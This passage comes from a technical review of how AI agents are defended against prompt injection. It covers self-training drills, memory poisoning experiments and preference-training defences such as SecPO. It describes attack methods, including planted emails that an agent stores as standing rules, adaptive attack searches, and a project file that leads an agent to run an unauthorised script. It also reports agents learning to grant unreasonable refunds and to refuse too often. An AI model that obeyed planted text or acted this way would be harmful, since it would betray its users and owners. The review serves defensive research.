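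But the profile is also where ClawdGo stores the scores. Resetting it erases the gains from earlier sessions by definition, whatever the agent might have learned. Suppose that one session changes the score of one dimension. The lowest starting score was 70, so the most that a single session can add to the average is

(100 − 70) / 12 = 2.5 points

Li and colleagues report that the reset agent gained 2.4 points, close to the maximum possible gain of 2.5. An agent with a perfect memory would have had the same limit in its first session. The comparison is also uneven because the agent that kept its memory had completed 21 sessions by the end, while the reset agent had completed four or five.

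The reset condition is also hard to reconstruct. If the agent restored its starting profile each time and then chose the lowest score, it would have trained insider risk in every session, but Li and colleagues report four dimensions. Either the agent chose differently in these sessions, or the reset was less complete than they say.

The unchanged average of 96.9 in the other condition is no more informative. Numbers in a file stay the same until something rewrites them, so a stable average doesn't show that the agent would still recognise the attacks it had practised.

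A researcher could test the memory properly by storing the scores separately from the lessons, where the agent can't access them, then running the same attacks with and without the written rules and having someone else judge the outcome. It would also help to include a page of advice written by a person, as 1Password did. If the agent's own rules work no better than that page, the practice sessions are a slower way to get the same benefit, since a security specialist could write the page in an afternoon.

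### Do phishing drills work on people?

There is so little direct evidence for ClawdGo that the case for it depends partly on an analogy with training people. Li and colleagues write that endogenous training applies a principle "proven in human cybersecurity", that regular phishing simulations and tabletop exercises build an intuition for threats that no filter can replace. They cite no study to support this. Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, are a separate practice from phishing simulations. There is now good field evidence on phishing simulations, and most of it is discouraging.

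In a typical simulation, an employer sends its staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a training page. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of these simulations at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The simulations used ten different emails and involved more than 19,500 employees. The centre had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw training that was either general or specific to the email, presented as a static page or an interactive exercise. Those in the control group saw an ordinary error page.

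Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. Whether employees clicked was not significantly related to how recently they had taken the annual security course. The wording of the email mattered far more. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 1.82% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy.

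Part of the explanation is that few people took in the training. In a typical exercise, only about one employee in ten clicked and so received any. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. Among people shown static pages, those who completed more of them were more likely to fail later.

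Older research was more favourable. Ho and colleagues trace many of the positive findings to laboratory exercises and to workplace studies without a proper control group, where a fall in clicks could mean only that the later emails were less convincing. The earlier randomised trials they review had results closer to their own. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training failed more often than those who did not. A later and smaller study by the same team found a slight benefit, but employees did just as well after an email warning them of consequences for failing again, which suggests the training worked mainly as a reminder. Rozema and Davis (2025) reproduced the negative result in another large-scale study, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

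Some drills may do harm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulations sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when successive emails used similar methods of persuasion, even though one would expect a lesson to carry over best between similar emails.

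They also found that the effect depended on the design of the training page. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious email, or how such emails play on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the effect. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because each page went with one particular email, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the finding fits the earlier advice to check a suspicious payment by a definite procedure.

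ClawdGo could still work. The most common problem with staff training is that people close the page, whereas an agent processes whatever its software puts in its context. An agent's notes also stay as they are, while Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people lost what they had learned within a few months. Both advantages come from differences between agents and employees, so results from staff drills can't be used to support them.

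That record doesn't support the remark about filters either. The San Diego researchers recommend that organisations focus on technical measures, including two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Such a password manager would have withheld the password in the 1Password login case, whatever the agent decided.

The staff trials are more useful to ClawdGo as an example of how to measure training. At UC San Diego Health, click rates on different emails varied by a factor of about seventeen, so a change between early and late results could have come from the emails rather than the training. Ho and colleagues could detect an effect as small as 2% because untrained employees received the same emails over the same months. ClawdGo's agent wrote its own attacks, and Li and colleagues did not test an untrained agent on the same ones, so a rise of 16 points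 may be due entirely to easier attacks.

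## Security lessons kept in files, and how they can be corrupted

People can write an agent's security lessons themselves, as a fixed list of rules or a short guide to judging requests. Other systems save lessons from the agent's past tasks and look them up when a similar task arrives. All of these methods leave the model unchanged and give the agent text that an attacker would like to control.

### Fixed rules from a security company

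The security company Adversa AI (2026) publishes SecureClaw, a free add-on for OpenClaw. ClawHub's *SecureClaw* listing gives all fifteen rules in full, with an instruction to always follow them. Some rules require judgement, such as treating all outside content as hostile and stopping if the agent notices itself reading private data and then sending it out in the same task. Others set a procedure. Before running a destructive command, for example, the agent must show its owner the exact command, what it changes and whether the owner can undo it, then wait for approval. Several rules make the agent run scripts that come with the add-on, such as a daily security audit.

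According to Adversa AI, SecureClaw covers all of OWASP's Top 10 for agents. This means each entry on the list has a corresponding rule or check, but it doesn't show that agents with the rules resist the attacks. The listing gives no attack success rate with or without them. Some rules will also be burdensome to follow. The private data rule counts emails as private, so an agent that reads and answers a message meets the condition for stopping. An owner who has to confirm every reply will probably stop reading the confirmation requests.

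### A guide tested on office work

1Password's advice file is also a vendor's work, but it comes with measurements. The agent has the 35-line file in context from the start of the task. Most of it concerns how to examine a request. One rule is to read a web address from right to left to find the domain that controls the page, and another is to read content before sharing it.

Meller reports results for eight models on thirty scenarios with a simulated mailbox, browser and password vault. Each model completed every scenario three times with the guide and three times without it. A model scored highest if it warned the user and refused the dangerous step, lower if it warned the user but went ahead, and lowest if it went ahead without noticing anything.

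| Model | Safety score without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |

The guide narrowed the range between models from 57 points to 5. A page of text cannot have taught the weaker models much, so they had probably already learned most of its content but did not apply it unprompted.

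The gains may be smaller outside the test, and Meller calls the results preliminary. The same people wrote the guide and the test, so they may have had the test in mind when writing the guide. The guide mentions none of the scenarios, but Meller attributes success on the one about passwords in meeting notes to the guide's rule about reading before sharing. The scenarios are also fixed, so nobody tried to design an attack that would get past the guide. Meller reports no score for harmless versions of the tasks, on which an agent that had become suspicious of every link would have done badly.

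### Lessons looked up when a similar case appears

A guide has to be short, because the agent reads all of it every time. A retrieval system can store thousands of lessons and show the agent only a few. In ReasoningBank, a published system of this kind, the model summarises each finished task, successful or failed, as a short item with a title, a description and guidance. When a new task arrives, the system adds the most similar items to the context. An agent that once dealt with a fraudulent invoice would then see the lesson from that task when the next odd invoice came in.

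*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a university-led team, is the closest test of this idea as a defence. The team had agents with ReasoningBank accumulate lessons from ordinary tasks mixed with 50 harmful ones. In some runs the lessons from the harmful tasks recorded only refusals, in others only completed harmful tasks, and in others both. The team then tested the agents on different harmful tasks. Stored refusals held down the attack success rate, even alongside lessons from completed harmful tasks, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

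This only partly tests defence against planted instructions, because the requests themselves were harmful and refusing them was correct. A memory full of refusals is the wrong example for an agent working on an honest user's task.

### How a poisoned entry survives

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed single pieces of planted text through five memory systems. They describe memory with two operations:

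*M_t* = *U*(*M_{t−1}*, *τ_t*)

*c_t* = *ρ*(*M_{t−1}*, *x_t*)

Here *M_t* is the memory's content after session *t*, and *τ_t* is the record of that session, including tool outputs. The update *U* turns the record into stored entries. Before each session, the retrieval step *ρ* selects the entries *c_t* that seem relevant to the user's request *x_t*, and the agent reads them together with the request.

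The attacker acts once, by adding text to one tool result in the first session. In one example, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

For that to happen, the system has to store the claim, retrieve it for a later task and show it to an agent, and the agent has to act on it. The table gives results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna over 93 task sequences. "Affected" means the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. For the last column, a second model repeatedly rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

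| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved, share of later tasks | Sequences affected | Affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, lost it more often. The systems differed more in retrieval, and retrieval did not always lead to action. For A-MEM, with the original text, the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed was

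0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.21

where 0.898 is the share of later tasks in which the text came up and 0.234 the share of those in which the agent acted on it.

The entry can also lead to more entries like it. If the agent forwards an invoice, its record of that session also goes into memory, and a later search may retrieve it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement. With the refined text in A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that returned poisoned material included at least one entry created or altered after the original attack.

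With Graphiti and the refined text, the agent obeyed the text in only 4.3% of sequences during the session where it first read it, but it obeyed later in 30.1%. A test that ended with the first session would have made the agent's judgement look sound.

A long harmless history weakens the attack, because the poisoned entry competes with everything else in memory. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. But Memora's agent obeyed at least once in 45% of sequences, and one leaked invoice may be enough for the attacker.

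These attacks have become easier to carry out. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would prevent it. Yang and colleagues planted their text only once. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attackers' documents could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, and that defensive prompts worked inconsistently.

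ClawdGo's rules are more exposed than most of these memories because the agent reads soul.md in every session, so a bad rule there reaches it without having to be retrieved by a search. The nearest comparison is Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in context. On sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the attack still affected around 15% of Letta's tasks after more than 30 sessions, while the other systems' shares fell. ClawdGo's thresholds for promoting a lesson might keep a planted one out, but nobody has published a test of them.

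### Wrong lessons with no attacker

An agent can also corrupt its own memory by drawing the wrong conclusion from real events. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its safety was steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds earn good ratings.

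The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which the agent's memory already contained misleading successes of this sort. Across seven models, the agents followed the past pattern at the expense of the customer or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Because the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the figure doesn't measure how often such bad lessons arise.

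Lessons can make an agent less safe even when each one is correct. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent distil strategies from ordinary software repairs, then gave it requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Zhao and colleagues used only lessons from harmless tasks and found the same direction of change in all seven models they tested. On harmful browser tasks, the attack success rate rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

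To test whether the longer prompt had caused this by distracting the model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The rates returned almost to their starting levels, at 38% and 17%, so the content of the lessons was responsible. Lessons from completed tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop, and attack success rose further when the agent retrieved more of them at once. Drills like ClawdGo's, which reward suspicion, could make an agent more likely to stop.

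When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. The instruction would also suit security memory poorly, because the agent is supposed to follow security rules even when a message is persuasive.

### The reviews of ClawdGo

In one of ClawHub's automated reviews of the add-on by Li and colleagues, dated 7 April 2026, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini rated version 1.3.2 benign with medium confidence. The review still flagged persistence as a concern because the add-on inserts or replaces a marked block in soul.md. It recommended that owners back up the file, read the add-on's starting lessons, and have the agent ask before each write.

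A review of the same version on 10 May noted the automatic saving of rules. It added that once the owner starts the self-training mode and sets an interval, the mode keeps sending exercises until the owner stops it. It also noted that the package's metadata names its owner only as "local-dev", so the registry could not verify who had made it. The reviewer treated this as a gap in the record, not a sign of bad intent.

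Neither review found malicious code, but that is less reassuring for a text-only add-on than for ordinary software, because the text itself changes the agent's behaviour. The May review did not run the add-on, so it could not examine the rules an agent would write after weeks of practice.

Each of these features is reasonable in a training tool, and the add-on's instructions disclose the file writes and the schedule. The risk comes from combining them, because an agent can practise on a schedule, draw a lesson and save it to a file that guides its ordinary work, all without its owner reading it. ClawdGo also builds exercises from outside reports, so an attacker may be able to influence what the agent practises.

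SecureClaw has a similar problem. ClawHub rated it "suspicious" with high confidence, partly because its hardening script adds directives to soul.md that remain after the owner uninstalls it. SecureClaw's own thirteenth rule forbids the agent from copying outside instructions into such files without explicit approval. The two add-ons might also conflict if an owner installed both, because SecureClaw checks soul.md for tampering every twelve hours and ClawdGo edits it as part of normal training.

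### Protecting the lessons

Making the rule file read-only prevents an attack from becoming permanent. The operating system stops the agent from changing the file during ordinary work, so a planted instruction may still fool the agent but cannot change its rules for later work. This is stronger than SecureClaw's check, which leaves the file unchecked for up to twelve hours at a time and relies on a possibly compromised agent to run the script. Read-only files suit guides written by people, but an agent that writes its own rules needs a separate place to propose changes.

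A person can then review those proposals before any take effect. Human review is the best protection against sincere mistakes such as the refund lesson, because they involve no attacker or suspicious source for software to detect. ClawdGo's limit of ten rules keeps the reviewer's work small. A reviewer can still approve a rule that sounds sensible but fails in practice, so it helps to see what the rule does.

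*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a lesson by restoring a later task to the moment before the agent reads the lesson, then running it once with the lesson and once with a neutral version. In the paper's example, the lesson comes from a careless note that equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace. The agent deletes project files the user wanted to keep when it reads this lesson, but deletes only temporary files when it reads the neutral version.

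Chen and colleagues used many such pairs to train a program that predicts which lessons are risky. The program also reads each lesson's provenance, the record of which task, actions and tool results it came from. Provenance prevents a stranger's claim from passing as the agent's own knowledge, as it can in OpenClaw's unlabelled memory. When the researchers scrambled the links in these records, the program got worse at identifying risky lessons on all three benchmarks. But a provenance record would not have exposed the refund lesson, because that lesson came from a real customer and a real rating.

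In the full system, a language model rewrites any lesson that the program flags, and the system withholds the lesson if it still looks risky. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, attacks succeeded 45–72% of the time with no defence, 9–27% with ExpGuard, and 11–29% with A-MemGuard, a rival memory defence. A standard prompt-injection classifier did little against planted false memories, which still succeeded 46–64% of the time, probably because a false memory need not look like a command.

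Automatic screening still leaves work for a person. On one benchmark, about 104 lessons in every 1,000 were risky. The screening program caught 72.5% of the risky lessons at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 lessons, a reviewer who read everything the program flagged would see about 165, 90 of them harmless, and would miss 29 risky ones.

Some bad lessons will therefore get through, and the owner needs a way to remove them. Deleting the bad entry is often not enough, because the agent may have written others under its influence, as in the A-MEM experiments. The owner then has to roll the memory back to a copy saved before the entry arrived. Rollback stops further harm once someone has discovered the bad lesson, but it requires dated versions and erases any good lessons the agent has learned since.

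## Training the weights: what the model is taught to prefer

Weight training changes the model's parameters. A planted email cannot alter these, though it can rewrite the rules an agent keeps in a file. A trainer collects inputs that contain attacks, sets a target output for each, such as the answer the user wanted, and adjusts the parameters until the model tends to produce it. The methods differ mostly in the target they set.

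### A separate role for untrusted text

The trainer first needs a way to show the model which text to distrust. StruQ, a defence first released in 2024, gives untrusted data its own message role. If a user wants an email summarised, the request goes into a "user" message and the email goes into a separate message whose role marks it as data. Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 successor, calls this role "input". Other systems use the existing "tool" role for the same purpose.

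*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software that joins these messages into one string can guarantee that all text stays in its assigned role. An email cannot end its own message and begin a new one from the user. It can still contain an imitation of the boundary, and a model that relies more on style than on tags may treat the imitation as real. Training is meant to make the model act on the text's assigned role.

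*SecPO*'s first author, Sizhe Chen, also led the work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, so the criticism below of those methods comes largely from the person who built them.

### From imitation to preference

StruQ trains the model by imitation. The trainer plants an instruction in the data and fine-tunes the model to give the answer it should have given if the instruction weren't there. This raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one.

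SecAlign, its first successor, trains the model on examples that each include a desirable answer and an undesirable one. The model learns to prefer the desirable answer, which means giving it a higher probability. Meta-SecAlign uses the same idea. Suppose an example from a general instruction dataset asks for a summary of a product review. The trainer draws a second example at random, perhaps a request to name three rivers, and inserts it at the beginning or end of the review. The undefended model generates both answers, so nobody has to write or label them by hand. Its summary of the original review becomes the desirable answer, and its list of rivers becomes the undesirable one.

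The method works well against the kind of attack it trains on. SEP is a benchmark of 9,160 inputs, each with an instruction planted in the data. An undefended Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, followed the planted instruction in 98.9% of cases, while a version trained with Meta-SecAlign did so in 2.9%. But three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text in response to the model, succeeded against the trained version between 90.1% and 94.0% of the time.

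Chen and colleagues blame two features of the training. The attacks came from a fixed template, so the model never trained on harder ones, and the loss (the quantity that training minimises) kept the model close to its insecure starting point.

### What the preference loss holds on to

Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a general method for training a model on pairs of answers. For each pair it minimises

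*L* = −log σ(*m*)

*m* = *β* log [*π_θ*(*y_w* | *x_inj*) / *π_undef*(*y_w* | *x_inj*)] − *β* log [*π_θ*(*y_l* | *x_inj*) / *π_undef*(*y_l* | *x_inj*)]

where *x_inj* is the attacked input, *y_w* the desirable answer and *y_l* the undesirable one. *π_θ*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *π_undef* is the same probability for the undefended model it started from. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the coefficient *β* sets how strongly the loss ties the two models together. The number *m* is called the margin.

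Regrouping the terms makes the loss easier to read. Let *R* be the log of the ratio between a model's probability for the user's answer and its probability for the attacker's. *R* is positive if the model favours the user and negative if it favours the attacker. Then

*m* = *β* (*R_θ* − *R_undef*)

with both values of *R* measured on the attacked input. DPO therefore measures how far the model has moved from where the undefended model stood. As *m* grows, the loss flattens out and each further example has less effect on the parameters.

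In a specific setting, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising

expected reward − *β* · KL(*π_θ*(· | *x_inj*) ‖ *π_undef*(· | *x_inj*))

where the reward is for secure answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' distributions of answers differ. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the undefended model. In DPO's usual applications this is sensible, because the original model is competent and the trainer wants to keep its abilities. In Meta-SecAlign the penalty applies to attacked inputs, where the undefended model tends to obey the attacker. The loss rewards the model for resisting the attack and also penalises it for moving too far from a model that gives in.

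### An ideal model as the reference

SecPO, short for Secure Preference Optimization, replaces the reference. The ideal defended model would meet two conditions. On an attacked input, it would behave as if the injection were absent:

*π_ideal*(· | *x_inj*) = *π_ideal*(· | *x_clean*)

On a clean input, it would behave like the undefended model, so that it lost none of its usefulness:

*π_ideal*(· | *x_clean*) = *π_undef*(· | *x_clean*)

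Together these give

*π_ideal*(· | *x_inj*) = *π_undef*(· | *x_clean*)

Nobody has such a model, but the trainer can compute the right-hand side. Training starts from the undefended model, and the trainer still has the clean version of each input, having added text to it to make the attacked version. A deployed agent has no clean copy of an attacked email, so this shortcut works only in training.

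The new loss is DPO's with one change. The trainer gives the undefended model the clean input instead of the attacked one, and the margin becomes

*m_SecPO* = *β* (*R_θ* on the attacked input − *R_undef* on the clean input)

The difference between the two margins depends on how much the injection sways the undefended model. If *D* is the amount by which the injection lowers that model's *R*, then *m_SecPO* = *m* − *βD*. Both losses push the parameters in the same direction for any one example, but SecPO multiplies the size of the push by

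(1 + e^*m*) / (1 + e^(*m* − *βD*))

where *m* is still the DPO margin. In a made-up example, the undefended model has *R* = 30 on the clean input, a strong preference for the user's answer, and the injection reduces this to −20. Then *D* = 50. With *β* = 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used, the push changes during training as follows.

| *R* of the model in training, on the attacked input | DPO margin | Size of push under DPO | Size of push under SecPO | Factor |
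|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.881 | 18.6 |
| 30 (same as on the clean input) | 5 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 74.7 |

By the second row, the model has moved so far from the undefended one that DPO's updates are close to zero, although the preference for the user's answer is still much weaker than on the clean input. SecPO's updates are still almost full strength. When an injection has no effect on the undefended model, *D* is zero and the factor is 1, so SecPO gives more weight in training to the injections that worked. A higher learning rate would instead enlarge the updates equally for every example.

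In a training run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open-weight model, DPO reduced the average log-probability of the undesirable answers to about −400, and the new loss, SecPO, reduced it to about −700. This larger reduction is weak evidence of security, and the attack tests matter more. At −400 the model would already never produce that exact text, and a differently worded answer would serve an attacker just as well.

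The proof that SecPO moves the model towards the ideal one assumes unlimited data, unlimited model capacity and a particular statistical model of preferences. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown that their answer pairs fit this preference model. Lowering *β* would also loosen DPO's tie to the reference model. Adaptive testing was too resource-intensive for the team to check such settings systematically, so a better-tuned DPO might close part of the gap.

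The training aims for a model that behaves exactly as if the injection were not there, so the model would not warn its user about the attempted attack. If a user asked it to list every request in an email, the training would push it to leave out the planted one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is meant only to teach the model to disregard injected content. They treat processing an instruction as data without obeying it as a separate goal.

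### Searching for strong attacks during training

SecPO's other change is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacks generated against its current version. For each example, the software runs eight searches side by side. Each begins from a template of a common type, such as a claim of authority or a false correction to the task. An attacker model proposes a version of the planted text, the model in training responds, and a third model scores the response from 1 to 10 for how far it carried out the planted instruction. The third model also explains the score and suggests improvements, which the attacker uses in the next round. After 30 rounds the search has tried

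8 × 30 = 240

versions, and the trainer uses the one with the highest score, whether or not it succeeded.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the attacks saved from the Llama run as a fixed set of 19,157 examples, and training took seven hours on eight GPUs. The larger model was therefore trained on attacks that the search had fitted to a different, weaker model.

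The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B on 1,024 SEP examples. Genetic and TAP are search methods that make up to 800 attempts per example, and PISmith is a learned attacker that makes ten. None of the three was used to generate the training attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign (DPO, fixed template) | DPO with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
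| Genetic | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The full method's worst result was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Better training attacks accounted for most of the improvement against PISmith. Against Genetic and TAP, the new loss mattered at least as much as the better training attacks, which supports the argument about the reference model. But although these two searches were not used in training, they resemble the one that was, since in all three a language model rewrites the text in response to feedback.

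The saved attacks also help with other training objectives. Chen and colleagues used them in the training data for SecOPD, a separate method for training models that reason before answering, and changed nothing else in that data. The success rate of the Genetic attack fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

### From short exercises to agents

Each of SecPO's training examples is a single instruction with some data attached. None involves an agent, so it was far from certain that the training would work for a model that calls tools over many steps. Chen and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. With up to 800 attempts per task, the Genetic attack succeeded on 8.8% of task pairs against SecPO, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model.

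The test used 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, so these rates correspond to 7, 63 and 65 successful attacks. Meta-SecAlign's training protected two of the 80 pairs. Attacks on OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5 succeeded on nine pairs, too close to SecPO's seven to rank the two. The subset included no banking tasks, and every model had an extra defence that repeats the user's request in the context. The paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack the released model.

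The training did little to reduce the model's usefulness. Chen and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks covering tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. The largest drop from the undefended Qwen3.6-27B was 0.9 percentage points, on school mathematics problems, and AgentDojo utility rose from 89.7% to 90.7%. One of the nine, DTaP, measures utility under attack, which rose from 65.8% to 74.5%, although the paper describes all nine as measures of benign utility.

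DTaP is also a larger security test, with 1,838 static attacks on realistic agent tasks. The attack success rate was 50.8% for the undefended model, 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% for SecPO. In one case, the user wants a diagnosis for a patient, and the planted text is an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. This is harder to resist than an instruction to name rivers, because it concerns the user's own task. Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis, while SecPO gave the right one. Over 481 cases of this type, the attack success rate was 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% for SecPO.

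The SecPO model also resisted instructions written into images, although its training used only text. Across three attacker goals, an adaptive attack using such images never succeeded against the SecPO model, but succeeded in 77–100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign.

The attacks that still worked usually presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and the attacker used a project file to claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a small script using outdated cryptography. The agent made the repair and wrote the script. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Successful attacks on AgentDojo cost the attacker only $34.90 on average.

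### Ranking the sources

OpenAI trains its models on a more general rule, the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when two conflict. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), a paper that extends the idea to images, traces the hierarchy to 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues, which ranked the system first, then the user, then tools. Another team then changed the model's architecture to represent each rank separately, and a third treated the problem as a reasoning exercise, using a dataset called VerIH.

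In an early test in 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that GPT-4o-mini's instruction hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injections. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison reports the conclusion that developers should not rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a training dataset that ranks instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user and tool. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes many safety problems to models following the wrong instruction when several conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) used the dataset with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model isn't given a fixed answer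 to imitate, so any response that respects the ranking can earn the reward.

Good scoring is difficult here for three reasons. A model may fail because the task was too hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong source, people may disagree about whether two instructions really conflict, and a model can score well by refusing everything. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* explains that the IH-Challenge tasks are deliberately simple so that a short Python program can score them, whereas the 2024 version relied on language models as judges. For example, the developer might forbid digits in the reply while the user asks for a number in digits, and the program only has to check the reply for digits. If the model could answer the user's request in words, a refusal need not count as success.

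Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks and generated new attacks against it during training. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while its helpfulness on general safety tests improved. The model also reached the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents.

That last result is the most relevant to agents but also the least informative, because the test uses static attacks. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.2% with static attacks and 78.8% with adaptive ones. The 16-benchmark average mixes several kinds of conflict, and The Decoder reports that the biggest gains were in conflicts between developers and users, which need not involve an outside attacker.

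A ranking is also most useful when instructions contradict each other. The project file that asked for an extra script did not contradict the user, who had said nothing about scripts. To refuse the file's request, the model also needs to learn that a tool result cannot add to the task. IH-Challenge may teach this too, but a higher score on direct conflicts would not show that it does.

### Reasoning about the planted instruction

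Some users want the agent to follow instructions in outside data. *ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to complete the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for an outreach letter based on a short résumé. Meta-SecAlign replied that it could see no tasks in the email. It had learned to disregard instructions in the data, even when the user asked it to carry them out.

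ReasAlign trains the model to reason before it answers. Each training example is a question about a Wikipedia passage that contains a planted, unrelated instruction. Some of these instructions are harmless, so that the model doesn't learn to look only for malicious content. The researchers give GPT-4o-mini the correct answer and mark the planted instruction, and it writes an analysis of the problem, reasoning that sets the instruction aside, and a final answer. They then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce all three parts.

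A second model checks the main model's reasoning when the system is in use. The researchers train it with DPO on pairs of arguments, one ending in the user's answer and the other in the attacker's. At each step, the main model writes three candidate thoughts, and the second model picks the best one to continue from.

On CyberSecEval2, where the data often contains instructions that the user needs, ReasAlign completed 94.6% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 56.4% for Meta-SecAlign and 78.2% for the undefended model. Attacks on ReasAlign succeeded 3.6% of the time. To test whether the reasoning was responsible, Li and colleagues trained another model on the same examples with only the final answers. Attacks on that model succeeded 21.8% of the time on CyberSecEval2 and 66.9% on SEP, compared with 1.1% on SEP for ReasAlign. The checker contributed little to ReasAlign's resistance,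 since the attack success rate on SEP was still only 4.6% when the main model wrote a single thought at each step.

The method also worked on agents. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.5% to 2.4%, with a slight loss of utility. But all of these benchmarks use static attacks, and an adaptive attacker could exploit the model's ability to follow some instructions in the data. The model may mistake a planted instruction that looks like one of Alice's tasks for something the user authorised. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing relevance with permission in this way, and consider the problem unsolved.

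### Learning from its own mistakes

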